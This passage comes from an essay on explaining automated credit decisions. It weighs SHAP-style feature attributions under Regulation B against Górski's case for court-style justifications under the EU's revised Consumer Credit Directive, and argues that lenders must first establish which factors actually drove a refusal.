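Defenders of attribution can build on this point. Regulation B's commentary has lenders compare factor scores with a baseline whether the model is simple or complex, and SHAP extends this kind of comparison to models without a points table. FinRegLab's tests show that a well-chosen version finds features that affect the model's output more than random or closely correlated ones do. The lender can also rerun the model to catch reasons that are plainly wrong. These arguments are convincing for a lender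 that wants to be accurate, but they answer Bordt and colleagues only if someone else can check the work. That requires the lender to choose one baseline and one method for all applicants in advance, write both down and give a supervisor access to the model.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that even an accurate technical explanation may give the applicant nothing to act on. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but the customer gains no real protection. His example is credit scoring under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles applicants to a clear explanation whenever their assessment involves automated processing of their data. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The same essay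 reports that a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as a court does, by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and the argument that connects them. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, and a Polish court that relies on an expert cannot justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided. For the example applicant, "missed payments: −40" would be far less useful than a justification that identifies the missed payment and the card balance, explains why the lender considers them relevant to repayment, and cites the rule or policy that led to refusal.

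The comparison with courts is weak because an appeal court can judge a ruling by its stated reasons, whatever the judge was thinking. A credit model's refusals result from its weights, so a letter citing missed payments would be false, however well argued, if other factors had led to the refusal. The lender therefore has to establish from the model which factors counted before writing the justification.
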